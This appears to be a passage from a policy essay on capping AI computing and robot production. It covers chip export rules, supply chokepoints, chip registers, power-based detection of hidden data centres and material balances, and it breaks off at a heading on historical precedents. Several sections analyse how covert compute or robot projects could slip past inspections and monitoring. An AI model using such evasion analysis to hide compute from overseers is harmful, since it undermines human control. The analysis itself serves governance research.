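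According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), "significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s, worth about $30 million at $40,000 each. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so a customer cannot get under the threshold by splitting its chips between linked sites. Data centres that already exceeded the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

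The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where officials see a risk of diversion. Qualifying American-owned customers are exempt from this requirement. The rule is fairly easy to apply because its main test is where a company has its headquarters. BIS already used the same test for chip exports in guidance it issued in May.

The rule could slow Chinese developers' model releases. Moonshot AI usually leaves six months between major releases and thinks the gap could grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to unnamed people cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The same article reports that the rule could delay the next flagship model from Z.AI, another Chinese company, until early 2027 or later.

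This is good evidence that access to chips matters, but weak evidence of how much. The rule is less than three weeks old, and the figures are forecasts by people in companies that want Washington to ease it. Z.AI's model was already late before the rule began, partly because American companies had become better at preventing *distillation*, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* likewise describes pressure from both the rule and American rivals.

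The rule also redirects chips instead of reducing their number. The Business Times reports that data centres in Asia have begun approaching American customers to replace Chinese ones, and the rent for an Nvidia B300 fell by 7% between the end of October and late November, to $7.19 an hour. If the chips end up with American AI companies, the rule will slow China but not the world as a whole. A global limit could use the same licences and customer checks, but the countries that control the supply would have to restrict their own companies too.

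### What China is building instead

Chinese firms have made the most progress in the less advanced parts of the chain. CXMT's share of the market for ordinary memory chips rose from 4% to 10% in the year to mid-2026, according to Counterpoint Research. Counterpoint lists no Chinese company among suppliers of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and TrendForce's *2026 Global HBM Market Forecast* says equipment restrictions are holding Chinese suppliers back.

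SMIC has kept its 5% share of foundry revenue while the market grew by 36% in a year, so its sales must have grown about as fast. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) reports that SMIC is closing the gap with Samsung. The gap has narrowed mainly because Samsung's share fell from 7% to 6% over the year to the third quarter. Revenue is a poor guide to SMIC's AI chip production, because much of it comes from older types of chip.

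SMIC can make fairly advanced chips without EUV machines by exposing each wafer several times on an older type of machine, though this costs more and spoils more chips. ASML can build about 130 of the best older machines in 2026, twice as many as it can build of the EUV type. A limit on EUV machines alone would therefore still let anyone allowed to buy the older ones make chips this way.

China is also trying to build its own EUV machine. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had a prototype that could produce EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The government's target for working chips was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

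Better software is a quicker substitute. Z.AI's newest model has 750 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned, and the company says it matches models with two to three trillion. Controls encourage this kind of efficiency, as they did in DeepSeek's case. They have so far kept China short of the best chips, but have also given it a strong reason to stop depending on those chips.

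### Electricity

Data centres, mines, chip plants and robot factories all need electricity, so a limit on power would reach much more of an automated economy than a limit on chips. New electricity supply is also slow to arrive.

Three companies make most of the world's large gas turbines: GE Vernova in the United States, Siemens Energy in Germany and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries in Japan. GE Vernova entered 2026 with orders and reservations for about 80 gigawatts, or four years of production at the 20 gigawatts a year it hoped to reach. Customers ordering large turbines in 2025 often faced waits of five to seven years.

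In 2025, buyers in the United States waited about two and a half years for large transformers, which change the voltage between power stations, transmission lines and big customers. More companies make these transformers than make large turbines, but the transformers need a special steel that only one American company produces. Grid connections take even longer. A typical American power plant that opened in 2023 had applied for its connection nearly five years earlier. In northern Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centres, the local utility warned in 2024 that the biggest new sites might wait up to seven years for a connection.

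The American, German and Japanese governments could restrict turbine sales, but a general power shortage would hurt ordinary users before it hurt AI companies. A B300 chip draws perhaps 2 kilowatts, including cooling. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, its electricity costs 16 cents an hour, while the chip rents for $7.19 an hour. If the price of power rose tenfold, electricity would still cost less than a quarter of the rent. An aluminium smelter uses about 14,000 kilowatt-hours to make a ton of metal, so the same increase would raise its power bill to $11,200 a ton, several times what the metal sells for. Smelters would close and households would struggle to pay their bills while data centres kept running.

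A fairer limit would apply only to large industrial users, for instance by requiring a permit for any new connection above 50 megawatts. In the United States, state regulators and utilities decide most such connections, while China's government controls its main grid companies directly. Some local authorities already reject data centres.

Companies can avoid the grid by generating their own power, so a power limit would have to cover on-site generation as well as grid connections. xAI started its Memphis data centre in 2024 with gas turbines on trailers, because the grid could not yet supply enough power. Other developers use gas engines, fuel cells, or solar panels with batteries. Small generators come from many more suppliers than large turbines do. Gas-fired sites usually need a pipeline and an air-pollution permit, which give officials two more places to stop them. A solar site needs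 neither, although one that supplied a steady gigawatt would cover roughly 100 square kilometres.

Turbines are also a poor chokepoint for a worldwide limit because some countries hardly need them. China installed more than 300 gigawatts of solar panels in 2025. Those panels produce about 40 gigawatts averaged over day and night, twice the capacity of all the gas turbines GE Vernova hoped to make in a year.

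### How many robots could the world make?

Denain and Rivière give the most detailed public estimate of how fast robot production could grow. They suppose that robots become able to do most manual work, so demand is almost unlimited and money is no obstacle. They estimate how many robots factories could be making per year by the end of 2030 if demand jumps at the end of 2027. They leave out robots that build robots and assume that ordinary human managers and engineers run the expansion.

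| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Recent doubling time | Clearly achievable by end of 2030, per year | Plausible, per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months | 1.5 to 3 million | 5 to 10 million |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months | 2 to 5 million | 8 to 15 million |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years | no detailed estimate | no detailed estimate |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years | no detailed estimate | no detailed estimate |
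| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years | 100 to 200 million | 300 to 500 million |

According to Denain and Rivière, making more than 15 million humanoids a year would require things to go unusually well. If output kept growing at its recent rate from 2025, it would pass 16 million in 2030. Plan A's fourfold annual cap would allow the same growth, so if they are right, limited factory capacity and parts supply would keep production below the cap until about 2030 without any law.

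One of the two methods behind these ranges compares robot production with production in past emergencies. The table shows the factor by which output grew each year, before and after a sudden jump in demand, so 2.8 means that production nearly tripled every year.

| Case | Yearly growth factor before | Yearly growth factor after |
|---|---|---|
| American fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 |
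| American tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 |
| American synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1 | 4.65 |
| Small piloted drones worldwide, Ukraine war | 1.11 | 1.32 |
| American and EU artillery shells, Ukraine war | about 1 | 1.7 |

In the cases that Denain and Rivière consider most comparable, the shock multiplied the yearly growth factor by 1.4 to 2.2. They assume that production of humanoid robots reaches 200,000 a year by the end of 2027 and is then doubling every nine months, a factor of 2.5 a year. The shock would raise this factor to between 3.5 and 5.5. After three years, production would be roughly 9 to 34 million a year, close to the 10 to 30 million they report.

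Their other estimates, based on factories and parts, are lower. In China, a robot factory could open six to nine months after work began if money were no object. Tesla's car plant in Shanghai went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. In Western countries, a new factory usually takes two years or more, although converting an old car plant takes only six to ten months. Making 10 million humanoids a year would require about 110 million square feet of factory space, or roughly 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas.

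The parts impose a tighter limit at first. The ceilings below show how many robots the world's present output of each part would support if all of it went into that type of robot. Other industries would keep buying the same parts, so the real ceilings are lower.

| Part | Humanoids a year | Four-legged robots a year |
|---|---|---|
| Planetary reducers | 500,000 | 750,000 |
| Cycloidal reducers | 500,000 | not given |
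| Strain wave reducers | 1 million | 1.5 million |
| Torque sensors and precise position sensors | 1.25 million | 2.5 million |
| Planetary roller screws | 1.5 million | not given |
| Ball screws and lead screws | 2.5 million | not given |
| Motion controllers | 3.75 million | 7.5 million |
| Servo motors | 4.5 million | 10 million |

A *reducer* is a set of gears that turns a motor's fast, weak rotation into the slow, strong movement of a joint. The world makes about 3 million precision planetary reducers a year, and a humanoid uses six, which gives the ceiling of 500,000 humanoids a year. PrimeBOT's assembly lines alone could use about a sixth of those reducers if they ran every day. Robots with very dexterous hands could need three times as many reducers in total, though warehouse robots can manage with simple grippers. Cameras, batteries and bearings are so plentiful that robots would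 barely affect their markets.

### Why reducers are a weaker chokepoint than lithography

Denain and Rivière expect reducer output to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030, even without a jump in demand. If demand does jump, they think output could grow 10- to 30-fold by 2030. ASML's planned rate of expansion, sustained for five years, would produce less than a fourfold increase.

The difference comes from how hard the products are to make. Reducers need parts accurate to micrometres, which good machine tools can achieve in an ordinary workshop. Advanced chips need very clean rooms and accuracy in nanometres, which is a thousand times finer. Japanese firms long dominated precision reducers, but Chinese competitors have entered the market with lower profit margins. Many of their customers and suppliers are in the same industrial districts, so they can test and improve designs quickly.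 Robot designers can also use fewer reducers or choose different types of joint. Nobody has found a comparably easy way to make the most advanced chips without ASML's machines.

A limit on reducers would be hard to enforce for the same reasons. Officials would have to watch many workshops, and reducers also go into industrial arms and machine tools. Japan could restrict its own firms, but this would mostly help their Chinese competitors.

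China has more control over robots than any other country. It makes around 90% of the world's strong rare-earth magnets, which allow a small motor to move a heavy limb, and refines a similar share of rare earths. After Beijing began requiring export licences for some magnets in April 2025, several foreign car plants had to stop work within weeks. Musk said the controls were affecting Tesla's humanoid robot too. But the quantities are small. If a humanoid needs 3 kilograms of magnets, 10 million would need 30,000 tonnes, around an eighth of the world's annual production.

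Chinese suppliers are just as important for other parts. Morgan Stanley estimated in 2025 that the parts for one version of Tesla's humanoid would cost $46,000 with Chinese suppliers and $131,000 without them. China could therefore slow foreign robot makers considerably for a few years. But China's own factories, which matter most for a worldwide cap, would be limited only if China chose to limit them.

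### Which chokepoints would last?

Today's waiting times reflect human engineers, human builders and investors who worry about building too much. AI systems that designed substitutes and robots that built factories around the clock would shorten most of them. As a rough judgement, from the weakest chokepoint to the strongest:

- **Reducers and other robot parts** might hold production back for a year or two. The technology is well understood, and robots could make the machine tools as well as the parts.
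- **Gas turbines and transformers** could delay growth for several years in countries with slow permitting, but solar panels, batteries and small generators already offer a way round the turbines.
- **Rare-earth magnets** might remain a problem for a few years outside China. Engineers can build motors without them, although those motors are usually heavier or less efficient, and new refineries need no secret technology.
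- **Advanced packaging and HBM** would be useful for a quick limit, but existing chipmakers know how to expand both. HBM would last longer because it needs new memory plants.
- **EUV lithography and the foundries that use it** would probably last longest.

ASML took 13 years to bring EUV from the first prototypes it sent to researchers in 2006 to widespread mass production in 2019. Its machines hit tens of thousands of tin droplets a second with a laser to produce light, then guide the light with extremely smooth mirrors. A better design on a computer would not remove the need to build such parts, test them and find out why they fail. Lee's point about unwritten know-how in chip plants also applies to making these machines. Even with a working machine, TSMC needs three to five years to build a plant and bring it to full output. If robots halved that time, it would still take about two years.

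Counting on much more than that would be risky. China's project may succeed by 2030 without help from highly capable AI, and such help could bring success sooner. The older lithography route already works, and although it makes chips more expensive, an automated economy could afford them. Even if robots and computing were ten times as expensive, Binder's economy could still double every 18 months. A chokepoint can do more than slow growth only if it makes production physically impossible, at least for a while.

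### Would a limit on chips hold back robots?

A strict enough limit on chips could delay the development of AI systems that control robots, because developers train these systems in large data centres. But once such a system exists, copying it to another robot requires very little computing.

Nvidia sells Jetson Thor, a computer for humanoid robots, for about $3,500. It does roughly a quarter as many calculations a second as an H100. If one advanced wafer yields 100 of its processors, 10 million robots would need 100,000 wafers, about 3% of those made in 2025. Jetson Thor also uses ordinary memory, so a limit on HBM or on the packaging that joins HBM to processors would not affect it.

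Plan A's figures show that a cap on chips might do little to limit robots. Its American caps for 2032 allow more than 60 H100-equivalents for each robot. If every robot used one H100-equivalent, which is several times what Jetson Thor provides, robots would use less than 2% of the permitted computing. The result is similar if robots rely on remote data centres for planning, since on Binder's figures the data-centre capacity needed to replace one worker's mental work costs only about $4,000.

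A limit on chips alone would therefore do more to delay the start of an industrial explosion than to slow it once capable robots existed. A government that wanted to slow robot production would have to count robots where companies assemble them. It could inspect twenty giant plants making 10 million humanoids a year, but production might not stay in giant plants. Ukraine's drone industry began in small workshops and grew to produce more than 2 million small piloted drones a year. Humanoids are harder to build than drones, but capable robots could do much of the assembly, and a workshop staffed by robots would need little from outside except power and parts.

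## Could outsiders check that a limit was kept?

Counting robots at the assembly plant works only if inspectors know about every plant. They would have to check the sites that companies and countries declare and search for undeclared ones. Under a cap on the reinvestment rate, unlike a cap on the number of machines, they would also have to find out what the machines make, because the same robot can build kitchens one week and robot parts the next.

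Most of the technical work so far concerns chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reviewed eight proposals for international AI agreements and found that they pay more attention to monitoring known chips than to finding hidden ones. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail first, because a dangerous project will need less computing as AI methods improve, and small sites are hard to find.

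### Registers and inspections for chips

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out one of the most detailed schemes in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt the development of AI that is smarter than people. Under their draft treaty, any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s (worth about $500,000 in 2025) would have to be in a declared facility.

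Within 120 days, each country hands over a register of these chips' locations, types and serial numbers, and updates it at least every 90 days. Owners who want to move chips give 14 days' notice and wait for approval. A broken chip counts as a working one until inspectors certify its destruction. Inspectors also follow new chips from the memory and processor plants through packaging to the data centre, and any plant they cannot monitor has to stop making AI chips.

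Inside a data centre, inspectors can use cameras and measure power, heat and network traffic. They can also rerun a sample of the declared work and compare the results. If these checks don't give enough assurance, the operator has to switch the chips off, which is much easier to verify than what a running chip is doing. Kokotajlo's group expects monitoring equipment to add 0.1 to 1% to the cost of a new data centre, according to 80,000 Hours.

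A chip's response time could also help to prove where it is. An inspector's server would send the chip a coded question that only that chip can answer, and time the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 5 milliseconds must be within 500 kilometres of the server. A slow reply proves little, because networks cause delays, and a chip without power cannot reply. Today's chips would need new software for such checks, and Scher and colleagues point out that owners could refuse to install it. They think hardware that could resist tampering by a capable government is two to five years away.

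### How small can a hidden data centre be?

Satellites can find most data centres with at least 10,000 H100-equivalents. A site of that size uses about 10 megawatts and usually needs cooling towers or chillers that are unusually large for a building of 2,000 square metres. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an image classifier that found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all the smaller ones. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same kind of chillers as a hotel or hospital, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container. The 10,000 figure is based on a single public analysis, so intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

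Electricity meters can reveal much smaller sites. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, calculates that 16 H100s draw about 26 kilowatts including cooling, as much as 20 American homes. They draw this power day and night, while most businesses use far less when they are closed. In one sample of 796 buildings that averaged more than 50 kilowatts, only six had an average load above 90% of their peak in a typical month.

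A small cluster is harder to spot behind the meter of a large factory or hospital. Parshall assumes that the host must use at least five times as much power as the chips, which leaves about 235,000 possible hosts in the United States for a 16-chip cluster. Inspectors could visit them at random. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one cluster, they need roughly

3 × possible hosts / hidden clusters

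visits. The next table spreads these over two years. It measures a training run by its total number of calculations and assumes that a visit always finds any chips that are there.

| Calculations in the training run | Hidden 16-chip clusters needed | Inspections a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 13 | 24,112 |
| 10^26 | 131 | 2,649 |
| 10^27 | 1,313 | 267 |

America's workplace-safety agency carries out about 30,000 inspections a year, so even the largest of these programmes is possible. But the number of inspections needed would grow quickly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of AI ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 calculations today would take 10^25 in about two years, and inspectors would need nine times as many visits to find the project.

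Utilities have already done something similar. In the early 2010s, cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year, at up to 4,000 sites that each used about as much power as a 16-chip cluster. The utility, BC Hydro, looked for theft by comparing the power entering each part of its network with the total on customers' meters. It eventually cut annual theft by more than 80%.

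BC Hydro could trust its own measurements, but foreign inspectors would have to rely on meters owned by the country they are checking. Parshall's method also does not cover sites that generate their own power. The method therefore suits a government policing its own companies much better than a country that suspects a rival government.

### How many chips go missing?

Chip smuggling gives some idea of how widely a chip limit might be evaded, but the wide ranges in estimates of it show how little outsiders know. Scher and colleagues think smugglers had probably brought 100,000 to 1 million H100s into China by 2025. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled in 2024 alone, with a median of 140,000.

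Sales records leave a gap of similar size. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI could match 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect further work to trace much of the rest, but that would still leave around a million chips, or 5% of the total, without a known owner.

Neither figure is a direct estimate of cheating under a treaty. Smuggled chips in China are hidden from Washington, but many may be in ordinary commercial data centres that Beijing could easily declare. If China joined an agreement, its police and customs officers could help to find them. But if Beijing wanted to hide chips, smuggled ones would be a good choice, because the manufacturers' records don't show where they went.

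### Why robots are harder to check

No robot part is as hard to replace as the key parts of AI chips, and many companies make robots from motors, gears and batteries that also go into cars and machine tools. Makers can also relabel their products. For example, a humanoid's arms and torso on a wheeled base could pass for an industrial arm.

A robot workshop is also hard to pick out from the air or by its power use. If a working humanoid used half a kilowatt on average, 50 of them would draw 25 kilowatts, about as much as 16 H100s. Drawing that much all night may seem strange in an office block, but not in a machine shop.

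Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, expects severe political obstacles to detailed regulation of mobile AI devices in sensitive areas such as weapons. A general-purpose robot that can work in a factory may also be able to load ammunition, so armies would probably resist detailed inspection of their robots.

**Serial numbers** would help with declared production. During the Second World War, Allied statisticians estimated German tank output from the numbers on captured tanks. If a maker numbers its products in order from 1, and the highest number in a sample of *k* is *m*, a good estimate of the total is

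*m* + *m*/*k* − 1

Allied analysts used serial numbers to estimate that Germany built 327 tanks in August 1942. German records later showed 342, while conventional intelligence had suggested 1,550. Inspectors could check a robot maker's declared output in the same way, by reading the serial numbers on 100 robots in shops and factories. The method does not work if the maker skips or repeats numbers, and it cannot measure the output of a plant whose robots never reach the sample.

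**Remote registration** would require each robot to identify itself over a network. American rules already require owners to register most drones, and require most registered drones to broadcast their identity and position in flight. Robot makers could also design machines that stop working unless they regularly receive a new code. That would probably catch most commercial cheating, since firms want software updates and repairs. But a government could order its own robot makers to leave the feature out.

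**Inspected zones** like Plan A's would let inspectors count what passes through the gates, as American and Soviet inspectors did under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. It let them watch certain former missile plants for 13 years, weigh any vehicle big enough to carry a missile and X-ray some of those vehicles. A humanoid robot fits in a much smaller box than a missile, so inspectors at a robot plant would have to scan almost every lorry. They would still have to search outside the zones for undeclared factories that look like ordinary ones.

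### A material balance for reducers

Inspectors could also count parts. A *material balance* compares the amount of something that factories made with the amount that inspectors can account for. For reducers, the gears in robot joints, it is

unexplained reducers = made − in declared robots − in other products − spares, scrap and additions to stock

Suppose the world makes 30 million precision reducers in a year, ten times the current output of planetary reducers, and declares 3 million humanoid robots with six reducers each. The errors below are illustrative standard deviations.

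| | Reducers (millions) | Error | Error (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made | 30 | 3% | 0.90 |
| In declared robots | 18 | 2% | 0.36 |
| In industrial arms, machine tools and other products | 9 | 10% | 0.90 |
| Spares, scrap and additions to stock | 3 | 20% | 0.60 |

The balance comes to zero, so nothing appears to be missing. If the errors are independent, the combined error is the square root of the sum of their squares, or 1.45 million reducers, enough for about 240,000 humanoids.

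Inspectors would have to decide how large a gap justifies an accusation. If they want false alarms in no more than 5% of years, they must ignore gaps smaller than 1.645 times the combined error, or 2.4 million reducers. A country that diverted exactly that many could build 400,000 secret humanoids and would have an even chance of escaping notice. Inspectors would have a 95% chance of noticing only if the diversion were twice as big, enough for 800,000 humanoids, or more than a quarter of the declared number.

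Better records would help, but not enough. Even if inspectors halved the errors in the figures for production and for other products, they would not have a 95% chance of noticing a diversion until it had supplied about 520,000 humanoids. A constant bias is worse than a random error. If makers consistently undercounted their output by 1%, the accounts would omit 300,000 reducers a year, enough for another 50,000 robots.

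The calculation also assumes that inspectors know every reducer maker and that each secret robot needs six reducers. If each needed only three, the same gap could hide twice as many robots. Separate balances for motors and position sensors would make cheating harder, because a hidden robot needs those too, but batteries and cameras are too plentiful for tracking them to help.

A balance for AI chips would be far more accurate than the one for robots because high-bandwidth memory has few other uses. Suppose the world makes 20 million chips with eight memory stacks each, and inspectors watch faulty stacks being destroyed. If the counts of stacks made and of stacks in declared chips each have an error of 0.1%, inspectors have a 95% chance of noticing a diversion of about 93,000 chips. That is 0.5% of the total, compared with 27% for the robots.

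### What nuclear inspectors can and cannot count

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses material balances to check that countries are not diverting uranium or plutonium to weapons. It treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as a *significant quantity*, roughly the amount from which a country could make a bomb. A large reprocessing plant can separate 8 tonnes of plutonium a year from spent fuel. With a measurement error of 1%, the usual standard for such plants, a year's balance has an error of 80 kilograms. A diversion would have to reach about 260 kilograms, or 33 significant quantities, for the balance alone to have a 95% chance of revealing it.

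Nuclear material accounts can have large gaps. In 2003 Japan reported that its accounts for the Tokai reprocessing plant were 206 kilograms of plutonium short, about 3% of all the plutonium the plant had separated since 1977. Officials blamed most of the gap on poor estimates of how much plutonium had ended up in waste or decayed. Nobody showed that any had left the plant, but the accounts alone could not rule it out.

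The IAEA therefore also relies on seals and cameras, with more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals according to IAEA figures quoted by Scher and colleagues. These measures apply to declared sites. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme alongside its declared facilities. The IAEA later obtained wider powers to visit undeclared sites and to take swabs, which can pick up microscopic traces of uranium or plutonium.

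Robots in a declared plant would be easier to check than plutonium, because inspectors can count robots one by one, while plutonium in a reprocessing plant is dissolved in acid and sticks to pipes. Undeclared production is the bigger problem, because a robot workshop needs no rare material and leaves no distinctive trace.

A robot limit could tolerate larger errors, however, because a few thousand extra robots would barely affect a large economy, while a few kilograms of plutonium can destroy a city. Having 400,000 hidden humanoids beside 3 million declared ones would be a nuisance if the aim were to soften job losses, but unacceptable if the aim were to stop a rival from secretly building a robot army.

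### What are the machines making?

A reinvestment cap also requires inspectors to look inside declared plants. Suppose a plant with 10,000 robots is declared as a kitchen factory but spends one shift in five making robot parts. At the 0.65 new robots per robot a year used in the growth arithmetic, it could supply parts for up to 1,300 robots a year. An inspector who arrives unannounced at a random shift has a 20% chance of catching the diversion, and 14 such visits give a 96% chance of catching it at least once. If the factory diverts only one shift in 50, the inspector needs about 150 visits for a similar chance. Even that many may not be enough if guards can hold the inspector at the gate while the robots change tools.

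Permanent cameras would work better, but they can only show what a part looks like. A small electric motor might go into a dishwasher or a robot's elbow. To classify it, inspectors would have to follow it to the buyer, and perhaps to the buyer's customers. They would face the same problem with a robot that a household buys and later sells to a factory.

It is similarly hard to check what computing is used for. Parshall cites research showing that inspectors can tell the training of a new AI model from the use of a finished one by how its power consumption varies over time. That helps to enforce a limit on training. But an AI system that designs a robot factory and one that answers customers' questions are both finished models in use. To tell them apart reliably, inspectors would probably have to see the work itself.

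This is a strong reason to cap the number of machines, or its growth, rather than the reinvested share. A government that insisted on capping the share could limit checks on use to the largest plants and count every robot elsewhere as reinvestment, which would be crude but enforceable.

### Could a hidden project keep pace?

The AI Futures Project accepts that some chips would remain outside an agreement. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that about 99% of the computing useful for AI progress is in large data centres, so the remainder would be too small to compete for the first few years, though not over decades. *Introducing Plan A*, an essay by a contributor to the scenario, puts the hidden share at 1.5% and says that a secret project of that size would need more than ten years to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself.

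The project's estimates are less certain than this suggests. *Additional research for Plan A*, a post by a team member, says that colleagues had different intuitions about covert projects and that substantial uncertainty remains. A reader's comment on the post quotes the underlying estimate that China could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% (80% range) of the world's AI computing without giving the United States clear evidence, assuming American officials carry out the plan competently. The median is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance that someone finds them later.

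Whether outsiders could check a limit depends heavily on how much a secret project could do with little hardware. One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement thinks researchers will probably discover a method that makes AI superhuman on modest hardware. Plan A would make this problem worse in one respect, because it requires companies to publish their AI research, and a hidden project could read about new methods as soon as anyone else. The team replies that the plan deliberately slows work on better algorithms and lets AI improve mainly through more computing, which a hidden project cannot copy. Another reader asks what would stop a secret laboratory from developing the forbidden algorithms itself, and the plan has no complete answer.

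Kokotajlo also argues that anyone who fears a hidden cluster of 100,000 chips should fear the present race even more, since the big companies could reach the same point much sooner with far more chips. This is a good argument for an agreement, but it doesn't show that the agreement would hold. Once the open projects have slowed down, a secret project could get ahead of them without matching their earlier speed.

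The case for ignoring small leaks is weaker for robots, because robots can help to build more robots. Suppose the declared stock grows at 0.265 a year under a 50% gross cap, while a hidden stock grows at 0.59 because its owner reinvests everything. If the hidden stock starts at a share *h* of the declared one, it catches up after

ln(1/*h*) / (0.59 − 0.265)

years. With *h* at 1.5%, that takes 13 years. With 400,000 hidden robots beside 3 million declared ones, it takes about six.

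A hidden industry of that size would need mines, power stations and factories, and inspectors would surely notice some of them long before the industry caught up. The threat also depends on how strict the cap is. Under Plan A's fourfold limit, the declared stock could grow faster than any self-sufficient hidden industry in Binder's main estimates, so a cheat would gain little. A stricter cap slows the economy more but also makes cheating more rewarding.

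### Phones, laptops and the computers inside robots

Plan A's registers leave out ordinary consumer devices. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* cites the plan's estimate that training one leading AI model would require linking 5 to 10% of the world's phones and computers. No government could do that secretly. The largest successful training run on scattered machines has reached only about 0.1% of the scale of the leading models, and even that run used AI chips.

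This protection would weaken if factories made many more devices. Plan A suggests that governments should act if production looks likely to reach about twice today's level. They could then cap output with tradable permits or require chips that cannot train AI. At present growth rates, production would double by the mid-2030s. In an industrial explosion it could double within a year or two, so production could reach the threshold just as inspectors were struggling to keep up with robots.

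Robots would add to the scattered chips. If each of the 80 million American robots allowed in 2032 carried a computer like Nvidia's Jetson Thor, which has about a quarter of an H100's speed, they would have the power of 20 million H100s. That is 13 times the median estimate for a hidden Chinese project. Like phones, the robots would be very inefficient for training, and diverting all 80 million from their work would be hard to hide. Still, a chip register that excluded robots would omit a lot of computing power.

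Scher and colleagues see the same danger in better algorithms. If the computing needed for a given ability keeps falling by a factor of three each year, ordinary computers will eventually be powerful enough to matter. They doubt that anyone could monitor all those computers and think it would be wrong to try, which is one reason their draft also restricts research.

### Secrecy and surveillance

Companies and armies would not want rivals to see their work. Foreign inspectors in a robot factory might learn how it makes its gears, and inspectors in a data centre might see military plans. The missile treaty dealt with this by keeping inspectors at the perimeter of the plants they watched. Scher and colleagues suggest more automatic monitoring and less access for foreigners at sensitive sites. Counting what passes through the gate would protect a robot maker's methods fairly well, but it would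 not show what the robots did inside.

The privacy of ordinary people is harder to protect. One critic of the AI Futures Project's plan objects that it would give governments physical access to nearly all the data passing through AI systems. If businesses and politicians came to depend on AI for advice, officials could read almost everything that mattered. Under the plan, some services would keep no record of customers' requests. But the critic says the plan fully guarantees this for only 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide and partly for another 100 million, leaving up to 100 billion with no such protection.

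In reply, the AI Futures Project says the plan would still work if a much larger share of computing had this protection. It also argues that surveillance would be worse if a few companies or governments controlled AI without public scrutiny. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* compares the rules for chips to those for addictive medicines, under which factories and pharmacies register and accept inspections. It adds that in January 2026 the United States already required chipmakers to check their customers' identities and security, and that few people noticed.

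These replies are convincing for chip registers, because a government can learn where large data centres are without reading anyone's messages. Power monitoring is more intrusive. Sacramento's utility gave police lists of customers who used more than 3.8 kilowatts on average, to help find cannabis growers. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, sued. Parshall's method could avoid most homes, because a 16-chip cluster uses about seven times as much power as Sacramento's threshold.

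The objection is strongest against a cap on the reinvested share. Inspectors would need some access to what AI systems are doing to tell one that plans robot factories from one that advises a political party. Tools that check a computation without revealing its contents might eventually help, but they would still need an agreed test of what counts as reinvestment. Household robots raise the same worry because they carry cameras and microphones through people's homes. Registering each robot's serial number when it leaves the factory, without tracking it afterwards, would be enough to enforce a cap on the number of robots.

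## Have governments limited industrial investment before?

No government is known to have capped the share of an industry's output that could be reinvested. But governments have limited how many warships, factories and data centres their industries could build, and how much of certain chemicals they could make. Some of these limits held for years. More often, producers built something similar that the rule did not cover, or built the same thing in another country.

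### Battleships, 1922 to 1936

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were building battleships that they could hardly afford. By 1921 Japan's navy was taking about a third of the government's budget. In February 1922 the three countries, with France and Italy, signed the Washington Naval Treaty, which capped the total tonnage of each navy's battleships and battlecruisers. The limits were 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. The treaty also stopped almost all construction of these ships for ten years.

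Under the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, the three largest navies scrapped or cancelled more than 60 ships. The treaty had no inspectors. Each country had to announce when it started a ship and how big the ship would be, and the others watched for violations. A battleship took about three years to build, and few yards were large enough, so a secret one was unlikely. Size was harder to check than number. In 1936 the Italian cruiser *Gorizia* stopped at Gibraltar for repairs, and the British dockyard found that it was well over the 10,000-ton limit for cruisers.

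The treaty limited the size of cruisers but not how many a country could have, so navies began building the largest cruisers allowed. A second treaty closed that gap in 1930. The shares were a more lasting problem. They roughly followed existing fleets, which helped the countries agree quickly but fixed Japan at 60% of the American total. Japan demanded equality, gave notice in 1934 and was free of the limits at the end of 1936. Within a year it had started the *Yamato*, a battleship of more than 60,000 tons. A robot cap that let every country multiply its existing stock could cause the same resentment in countries that started behind.

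### Building licences and share issues

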